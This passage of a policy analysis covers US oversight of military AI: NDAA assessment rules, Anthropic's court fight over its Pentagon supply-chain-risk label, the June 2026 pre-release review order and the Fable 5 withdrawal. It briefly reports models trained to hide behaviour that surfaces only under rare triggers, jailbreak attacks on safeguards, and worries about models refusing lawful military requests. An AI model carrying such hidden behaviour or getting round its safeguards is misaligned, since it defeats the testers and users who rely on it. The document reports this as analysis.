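Congress ordered such a standard in the defense authorization act of December 2025, three weeks before Hegseth's AI strategy. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) required the Pentagon to set up a team by June 1, 2026, and gave the team until June 2027 to write a framework for assessing AI models. The framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures, security and ethical principles, and should match the level of assessment to the risk of each use. The Pentagon must assess all its major AI systems by January 1, 2028. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive these duties because they are statutory.

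The schedule is slow compared with the rule that new models reach the forces within 30 days. By the first deadline for assessments, the Pentagon could have replaced its models several times. The act also puts the CDAO, the office Hegseth told to speed up deployment, in charge of the team. The act does not name DOT&E as a member, though Hegseth could add it. Congress set no minimum performance, so the team could write a lax framework and still comply.

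The definition of a major system leaves out some of the riskiest uses. A system counts only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year and it affects an important information system. Systems in research or testing that have not been deployed operationally are exempt. GenAI.mil should easily have enough users, but a tool that helps 60 officers choose targets would not. Basumallik and colleagues also object that the most powerful systems may have few users. Frontier models could reach small groups years before they become major systems under the act.

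Other provisions deal with longer-term risks. A steering committee of senior officials must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, on the risks of advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence. The committee was due to be set up by April 1, 2026, but at the end of June no public document showed whether it had been. The Pentagon can still waive its policy on autonomous weapons, which requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it must tell Congress within 30 days.

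Congress tried to protect the testing office as well. The act requires Hegseth to request enough money for it to do its job and generally bars him from cutting seven named test programs before October 2027. A House version of the next defense act has a section on the office's deputy director positions, whose senior rank Hegseth abolished.

In June 2026, by contrast, President Trump ordered Hegseth to revise buying rules within 120 days so that the forces quickly get the most advanced models from several companies. Basumallik and colleagues find it unclear whether anyone will coordinate this revision with the slower work on the assessment framework. If nobody does, the Pentagon could finish its new purchasing rules well before it has agreed how to test what it buys.

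Drafts of the 2027 defense act also contain rules on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the Pentagon. These would help the military services learn from one another's failures, something the January memo does not explicitly require. A commercial model's developer and civilian customers would benefit only if the Pentagon passed the reports on.

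## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on use

The January 2026 strategy required the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. Anthropic refused to accept this language for its Claude models. In early March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from its systems on national security grounds. The two sides then went to court, which made many of their emails, contract terms and sworn statements public. This is the best-documented case in either country of how a government responded when an AI developer refused its military's terms.

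### From a $200 million contract to a blacklist

Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the two sides agree on most of the facts. American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it for Top Secret projects. Anthropic's July 2025 award from the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, was to run for two years.

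Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than those for its other customers. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Nobody at the Pentagon had described these limits as a security risk.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on autonomous killing and mass surveillance. Hegseth's January strategy then made this demand a rule for all suppliers.

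Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two bans. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, given the harm a mistake could do. This was a judgment about test results, and better models could change it. He objected to surveillance because AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address. Agencies can often buy personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine millions of those records into profiles of individuals.

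American law doesn't ban autonomous weapons either, and the Pentagon can waive its own policy on them. Anthropic's terms were therefore stricter than "any lawful use" in the areas where the law set few limits. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two sides were arguing about who would decide on such uses, and the outcome didn't affect any planned operation.

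Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second implies that it is indispensable.

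Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and other heavy users six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

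Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei a new contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove Claude from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of the later appeals court opinion, dates that order March 6.

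Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic lost its contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a law school's case database, records that the Pentagon canceled them, but government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts.

### What Anthropic could do to a model in use

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, but the evidence does not support this. Once Anthropic delivers Claude Gov to the Pentagon or a large contractor, it cannot access, change or shut down that copy, unlike the two commercial models it switched off in June 2026. The government's lawyers eventually stopped relying on Michael's claim.

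They argued instead that Anthropic might hide an unwanted change in a future version. Training can make a model refuse its users. In 2025 the ordinary commercial Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, and a refusal during a battle could be much worse.

The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, which gives the Pentagon a defense against hidden changes. They give the model prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The government offered no evidence that the tests would miss a hidden change, and Lin counted this against the government.

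I think she gave the tests a little too much credit. They would probably catch a model that refuses common military requests, but they could miss one trained to misbehave only in rare circumstances. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that they had trained models to have this kind of hidden behavior and that standard safety training failed to remove it. But the same worry applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It singled out Anthropic only because it no longer trusted the company.

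Under this arrangement, Anthropic also could not see users' prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov assigned to them. It heard about problems only if the Pentagon told it, much as DeepSeek hears about failures only if the PLA reports them. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing its two bans, and it would probably never have found out if an officer had broken them.

### Two laws and two courts

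Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) treats them as separate powers. Challenges under one of them, a 2018 law, go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two places. It filed both cases on March 9.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
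| Risk covered | "An adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage, extract data from or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Main safeguard | Written finding that milder measures won't do, with an explanation to Congress | Notice and a chance to respond, which the government can postpone in urgent cases |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
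| Outcome | Judge ruled for Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | Panel ruled for the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

In San Francisco, Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26. It suspended the § 3252 designation, Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors, but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. On August 27 she ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, violating the First Amendment, and had denied it due process by acting without notice. She also found that § 3252 did not cover Anthropic, because Congress wrote the law to address covert sabotage and Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

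The procedure was also poor. Hegseth gave Congress no discussion of milder measures, and Michael wrote the memo justifying the label one business day after Hegseth announced it. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from dealing with Anthropic. Lin rejected outright only Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government. On April 8 it declined to suspend the § 4713 designation, so the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude despite the injunction in San Francisco. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon buys vital technology during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas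 and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the designation.

Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude posed a risk covered by the law, and they rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes their concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

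Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), she read the 2018 law as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it. In her view, Congress was worried about hostile states, and the law does not describe a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. Frazier takes a similar view in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), criticizing the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's statements describe a different kind of threat.

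The wording of the laws explains some of the disagreement between the courts. It is easier to call Anthropic "any person" than "an adversary", and "otherwise manipulate" is a loose phrase. But the wording does not explain why they disagreed about retaliation, because the same First Amendment applied to the same events. There, they differed over the government's motive. Lin pointed to the insults in Trump's and Hegseth's posts and to the timing of the punishment, which came the day after Amodei's public refusal. In its April order, the appeals court had already named the refusal itself as the impetus.

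Good evidence supports the appeals court's version. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public statement and made it conditional on the contract term. Lin answers that press coverage of the dispute had already begun, and that government lawyers later said the risk would have remained whatever Anthropic signed. Both the refusal and the publicity probably mattered. It would be more worrying for restraint if the refusal alone was the cause, because a developer could then not protect itself by objecting quietly.

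Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the majority gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

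The court had not announced a decision on the petition by November 20. That day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they show that the panel's decision may not be final.

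### Who should decide

The Pentagon's first argument is that decisions about military use belong to elected officials. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress decides what they may lawfully do, whereas nobody elected Amodei. A company that thinks surveillance law is out of date can ask Congress to change it, like anybody else. If Anthropic can forbid mass surveillance, another supplier could forbid the use of its products to help a particular ally, and people who like the first restriction might oppose the second.

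The Pentagon also has practical reasons for its position, since commanders need to know that a tool will work when they use it. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the bans. If that is accurate, an officer facing an attack might have needed Anthropic's permission to respond. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned how the military used Claude in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use, but an official could reasonably worry that it would object to a later one.

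Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed a brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", but objects to a supplier keeping some control over lawful military uses once the military depends on its product.

Anthropic's side agrees that the Pentagon makes military decisions, as Amodei said in his public refusal. But a supplier may decide what it sells and on what terms, and the customer may go elsewhere. Anthropic also knows more than its customers about how its model fails, so a ban on autonomous killing is partly a safety warning. A fixed limit doesn't put the company in the chain of command, because officers who know about it in advance can plan around it, as they do with a missile's range.

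The label is the hardest part of the Pentagon's conduct to defend. Everyone in the case accepts that the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude. It could have done so at any time, with Anthropic's help, while still insisting on "any lawful use" from everyone else. Its best reason for going further is that it also gets Claude through other contractors' products, so ending its own contract would not remove Claude completely. But Michael didn't mention this in his memo, and Lin noted that ordinary purchasing rules seem able to deal with subcontractors. The government's later conduct also makes it hard to believe that it saw Anthropic as a likely saboteur. In April 2026, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using the model.

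I find the Pentagon's argument persuasive against a vendor that must approve exceptions during an operation, but weak against one that has published two limits and offered to leave. The argument about elected government supports changing suppliers, but it isn't a reason for the old supplier to lose its business with the housing finance regulator.

### What other developers accepted

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. It published part of the contract, which lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two objections and also objected to automated high-stakes decisions such as social scoring. But the published clause forbids the models from directing weapons independently only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. A few days later, after criticism,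 OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

OpenAI relied more on technical safeguards. It said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety filters and involve security-cleared employees. Anthropic had a stricter ban and no way to enforce it, while OpenAI accepted looser wording but may be better placed to notice a violation. Outsiders can't check how well the filters work on a classified network. Amodei called them "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that leaked in early March.

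Other developers seem to have kept fewer limits on use. The press reported in February that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems, and the company has not announced any exceptions. In April The Information reported that Google had agreed to any lawful government purpose. Under the reported contract, the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no veto and must adjust its safety settings at the government's request. The full contracts are not public, so these comparisons depend on what the companies or their critics chose to reveal.

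The label cannot explain the larger change in company policies, which came earlier. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024. Meta opened Llama to US defense agencies that November, and Google removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025. The prospect of defense business may have encouraged all of these decisions, but so may rivalry with China and a change in political mood. Anthropic also loosened its terms, mostly during the negotiations, before anyone had punished it.

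### Effects on other companies

Some effects of the government's actions are well documented. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies ordered an end to their use of Claude. One Anthropic partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. Trade associations told Lin that their members had seen contracts end and partnerships freeze, but gave no count.

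Safety work may also have suffered. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build a filter for dangerous questions about nuclear weapons, paused work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. It is unclear whether the orders affected the filter.

The dispute also divided staff at rival companies. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in March over the company's Pentagon deal. OpenAI revised its wording on surveillance, though this may have had as much to do with public criticism as with staff objections. The objections aren't evidence that either company otherwise changed course.

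Larger claims about the industry's future are still predictions. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advise contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, which could reduce Anthropic's sales even without official enforcement. No company has publicly said that it withdrew a bid or dropped a safety limit because of what happened to Anthropic, but such decisions would be hard to detect because companies have little reason to announce that they were intimidated.

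Anthropic's losses are also partly a forecast. It estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of the July 2025 agreement, so refusing would have cost Anthropic far more than the contract. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had grown since the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had protected the company during those months.

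A presidential memo issued in June 2026 may matter more than the government's punishment of Anthropic because it applies to every supplier. Constantin reports that it barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves first. This addresses the Pentagon's fear of a sudden shutdown. Depending on how officials apply it, the rule could also delay a developer's repair of a dangerous fault, or prevent OpenAI from tightening the filters it kept control over.

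### Leverage in a market system

The United States put heavy pressure on Anthropic without owning any part of it or passing a new law. It could do so because the government is a large customer, its contractors are customers too, and many other companies want to stay on good terms with both. Closer integration increases this leverage, because a developer with more defense business has more to lose. Anthropic still depended only modestly on that business, which may be one reason it was able to refuse.

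The United States differs from China in what a company can do after refusing a military request. There is no public record of a Chinese developer refusing a PLA request and then suing over the consequences. Anthropic refused openly and won in one court. It kept selling to other customers while its lawyers, former officials and even competitors' employees argued its case in public.

The Pentagon still went ahead with removing Claude from its classified systems. Its chief technology officer said in September that about 90 percent of the classified AI work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest should follow by the end of the month. The move was taking longer than the 180 days ordered in March, perhaps because Claude was hard to replace. Anthropic's refusal ended its own part in the work, but the Pentagon went on using AI from companies that had accepted broader terms. A rehearing could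 remove the label, but no judge in either case has suggested that the Pentagon must buy Claude again.

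## What the US government learns before a model is released

No federal law requires an American developer to show the government a new model before releasing it, whereas China requires companies to register public chatbots. The big American developers show officials their models under voluntary arrangements. At first their main contact was a small civilian office in the Commerce Department. In June 2026 President Trump gave the leading role in judging cyber risks to the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that breaks foreign codes and protects American ones.

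### Who tests, and who sees the results

The civilian office is the center that measured how easily attackers can hijack DeepSeek's models. It opened under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Late that year it and its British counterpart tested an updated Claude model and OpenAI's o1 for skill at cyberattacks, biology and software development, and published reports on both.

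The center has since weakened. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In April 2026 the administration hired and fired a director within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The center then stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that officials could soften findings to please the industry, while others expect closer ties to the president to bring the center more money and attention.

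Security agencies run the tests that require classified information. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration began testing Claude for dangerous knowledge of nuclear weapons. Anthropic's engineers could not see most of what the testers knew, so the agency wrote a list of warning signs it could share with them, which Anthropic used to build its filter for nuclear questions.

Classified testing of cyber skills also predates Trump's order. In October 2024, Biden signed a national security memorandum that made the Commerce center the main contact for developers and told the NSA to build classified cyber tests. Trump replaced that memorandum on June 5, 2026, with one on faster military and intelligence use of AI, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026).

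| Route | Testers | What they test | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with developers, from 2024 | Commerce Department's center, sometimes with the British institute | Cyber and biological skills, strength of safeguards | Government and developer; the public too, until mid-2026 |
| Nuclear tests, from 2024 | National Nuclear Security Administration | Dangerous knowledge of nuclear weapons | Government; the developer gets what it is cleared to read |
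| June 2026 executive order | Security agencies, with the NSA's director making the final decision | Advanced cyber skills | Government; developers "as appropriate" |

### How the June 2026 order works

Trump signed the order on June 2, and its text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency had 60 days to set up two things, a classified benchmark of cyber skills and a voluntary framework for developers. A company that takes part goes through roughly these steps:

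1. It asks the government whether a model it is developing is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, based on the classified benchmark and after consulting other officials.
2. If the model is covered, the company gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to anyone else. The government accepts rules on confidentiality and intellectual property.
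3. The company and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as firms that defend critical infrastructure, who get the model early.
4. The company releases the model more widely.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, and the public may wait longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The draft did not list the Commerce Department, which runs the civilian testing center, among the agencies to consult. The signed order does, but gives the department only an advisory role. In May, Trump canceled the signing of a draft a few hours before the ceremony because he feared it would slow American firms in their competition with China, according to Just Security, a legal forum.

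The framework leaves some gaps. The benchmark covers only cyber skills, so a model that was dangerous in biology but harmless in cyber would not be a covered model. Open-weight models are outside the framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework expressly avoids restricting them after release. It also reports that companies join partly to stay in the government's "good graces". The access period also depends on a planned release. A developer may submit a model it intends to keep for its own research, but the order does not prompt it to.

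### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The new policy's first big test came before the framework existed. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it and its sister model Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all users.

The government already knew Fable fairly well. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), US officials, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. The department's letter gave no details of the department's concern. Anthropic says that officials verbally described a narrower trick, asking the model to read a particular body of code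 and fix the flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any trick.

That is one side's account, and the department has not published its evidence. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Amazon executives and NSA reviewers had raised the concerns. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells its models, so it is unlikely to have complained out of malice. The prelaunch testers and the department seem to have had no shared view of how bad a jailbreak must be before a model is withdrawn, since Anthropic had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks would exist. The testers may instead have missed a serious problem, but that seems less likely. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary and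 suggests that the administration was mainly continuing its feud with Anthropic.

On June 26 the department let a group of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes them as American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the remaining controls in a June 30 letter, and Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day. In return, Baran reports, Anthropic had promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work out release procedures with the government for current and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back. The government had used its leverage to obtain continuing safety information that it had not managed to require by law.

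The legal basis was weak. Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But a model's answers don't exist until someone asks for them, and the Commerce Department had previously held that potential access does not count, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. The department could have listed the models themselves as controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that created a category for them. Anthropic negotiated a resolution within 18 days, so the legal theory remains untested.

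OpenAI avoided a similar order by agreeing to a request. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) quotes the company as saying that this should not become the "long-term default". The public got the model on July 9 (Coleman, 2026). What officials learned in those 13 days is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delay made the model safer.

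### Is it a license?

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks these events amount to licensing. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in Lawfare, Conner (2026) uses the phrase "de facto AI model licensing system" and lists what the public still doesn't know, including which models the framework covers. The fullest version of the case is Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Conner argues there that the government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when everybody else may have it, all without authorization from Congress. A company can refuse, but in Conner's view the threat works without being repeated, because every company has seen what happened to Anthropic, first over its Pentagon contract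 and then in June.

Trump's opponents are not alone in this view. In June, a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had already called the order an involuntary licensing regime in practice (*What Should Be Done*, 2026).

The counter-argument is that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing. A White House official said in July that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. Another Just Security essay argues that the president could not have created a permit system on his own, because courts would strike it down unless Congress had passed a law authorizing it. A company that released a covered model tomorrow without telling anyone would apparently break no rule. Some supporters of mandatory review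 therefore have the opposite complaint. The Just Security essay on what the order got right calls the classified benchmark a sturdy foundation but regrets that companies can ignore it.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the government's own index of its records, which officials had to produce in court. Twenty-eight of the 30 records are messages to AI laboratories naming the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The earliest is from June 25, one day before OpenAI's limited preview and more than five weeks before officials finished the framework. So the government was clearing early users individually while its spokesman said that the scope of releases was up to the companies. However, officials took the names from customer lists that the companies had supplied, so they appear to have checked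 the companies' choices rather than chosen the users themselves. The index lists no refusal of a public release, but the plaintiff had not asked for such records.

"Licensing in practice" fairly describes what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June and July. It is less clear whether the phrase still fits, because no public case shows what would happen to a developer that declined to take part. The system is worse than an ordinary license in one respect, because a license applicant can normally read the criteria and appeal a refusal. Conner accepts that a government may need to hold back a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted against Mythos too. He proposes a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Anthropic asked for something similar on the day it withdrew its models, saying that the government should be able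 to block unsafe releases under a law with clear and fair procedures.

A review that only American developers face also puts them at a disadvantage. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 17, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules". Axios quotes a lobbyist who says the framework was never meant for models like Kimi. The objection is reasonable, but a two-week delay is short compared with the months by which Chinese open-weight models usually trail the best American ones.

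### Where the information goes

Most safety information now goes from developers to the government. Officials get customer lists, early access to models and, at least from Anthropic, reports of malicious use. The June order also created a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, which the administration launched in July as Gold Eagle. Protect Democracy (2026), a nonprofit that sued for the framework's text, told the court that Gold Eagle depends on legal protections for companies that share cyber threat information, and that these protections were due to expire on September 30.

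The government shares much less with developers than it learns from them. The order directs agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the nuclear agency's list shows that useful sharing is possible. But in June Anthropic had to work out from a conversation why the government had stopped it from selling its best models. A company that doesn't know which test its model failed can't fix the fault, and its competitors can't fix the same fault in their own models.

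Developers have started to share more with one another, partly because of that episode. Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale has four measures: how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broad that capability is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easy the jailbreak is to discover (Quartz, 2026). A jailbreak that exposes a few known software flaws should rate low on the first measure, however easy it is to find. Anthropic published the draft so that companies and governments could describe a jailbreak in the same terms. A common scale might have prevented the June withdrawal, or at least forced the department to explain it.

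The public gets the least information, and the clearest example is the framework. The administration gave the details only to participating companies, so allied governments didn't know them either, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The thresholds and the list of trusted partners were also secret (Fortune, 2026). More than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked for the framework's release, Semafor reported. Protect Democracy sued on September 1. A first batch of 132 pages revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On October 30 the government told the group that it would withhold the remaining 60 pages it had found, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information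 on AI Testing Framework*.

The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. Officials cited national security, the president's right to confidential advice, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as reasons for withholding it. The 2015 law encourages companies to tell the government about threats, partly by keeping what they share out of public records. That protection makes sense for a customer list or an unrepaired flaw, but it is a poor reason to hide the rules of the review, which no company submitted in confidence.

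### When secrecy helps

Secrecy is easiest to justify when a flaw has not been fixed. Suppose a developer testing an unreleased model finds a mathematical weakness in some of the encryption that protects the internet. It could tell the government first and publicly announce only that a problem exists, without naming the algorithm or explaining the attack.

Officials could then press the operators of sensitive networks to change their encryption, and warn allied governments, before attackers knew enough to use the weakness. Publishing everything at once would inform attackers and defenders at the same time, and replacing encryption across a large network is slow.

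Even here, there would be drawbacks. A bank could not tell whether its systems used the weak algorithm, and independent mathematicians could not check how serious the weakness was. The NSA would also have conflicting interests, because it breaks into foreign networks and could use the weakness while others were still exposed. The June order gives the NSA a consulting role in the clearinghouse for software flaws and sets no deadline for warning the public about them.

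### More testing, and less of it visible

Closer ties to security agencies have probably increased the testing of models' cyber skills. Agencies had to build a benchmark, Anthropic promised wider early access to future models, and the White House briefed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the framework. The evidence is indirect, because nobody has published how many models the NSA has tested or whether any failed. Testing was already substantial before the order, as the work on Fable shows.

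The same ties have also made test results less public. In 2024 anyone could read government testers' findings on Claude and o1, but in late 2026 the main cyber benchmark is classified and the civilian center publishes nothing. The center's lack of publications may have more to do with its lost directors and small budget than with the NSA, and the AP report gives no official explanation. Whatever the reason, a hospital choosing a model can't see the results, and neither can a developer that would like to learn from another's failure. Tests for dangers other than cyberattacks depend heavily on the center, so gains in cyber testing may have come with losses in other areas.

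Some of this secrecy is necessary. Publishing the hacking tests would let developers train their models to pass them and show enemies which attacks American defenders worry about. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple measure, such as the computing power used in training, so that companies know whether to expect a review. The same article describes a bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. Congress would then hear about a case like Fable from the government, but other developers still might not hear about it.

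## Talks and rules between governments

In 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents and to discuss how they test advanced models. Beijing is unlikely to learn much about the rules for US pre-release reviews, though, because the US government kept them even from its allies. According to Washington, Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Neither government has published a way to check whether these promises are kept. Military-civil integration makes checking harder, because both armed forces use models that companies also offer to civilians, but some of the biggest obstacles have little to do with integration.

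### Promises about military AI

In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues write that the two leaders also agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the published statement doesn't go that far. It doesn't rule out software that searches radar and satellite data for signs of an attack, and an officer who launched missiles because of a false alarm from such software would still count as a human in control.

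Neither side can inspect the other's nuclear command system, but the promise not to let a machine start a nuclear war is still credible because each leader has strong reasons of his own to keep it. Promises about conventional weapons are harder to trust, since a state could win battles by letting software act faster than people can.

Most other commitments come from a series of summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023.

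| Commitment | States endorsing it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | about 60 | Yes | Yes |
| US-drafted political declaration, 2023 | nearly 60 | Yes | No |
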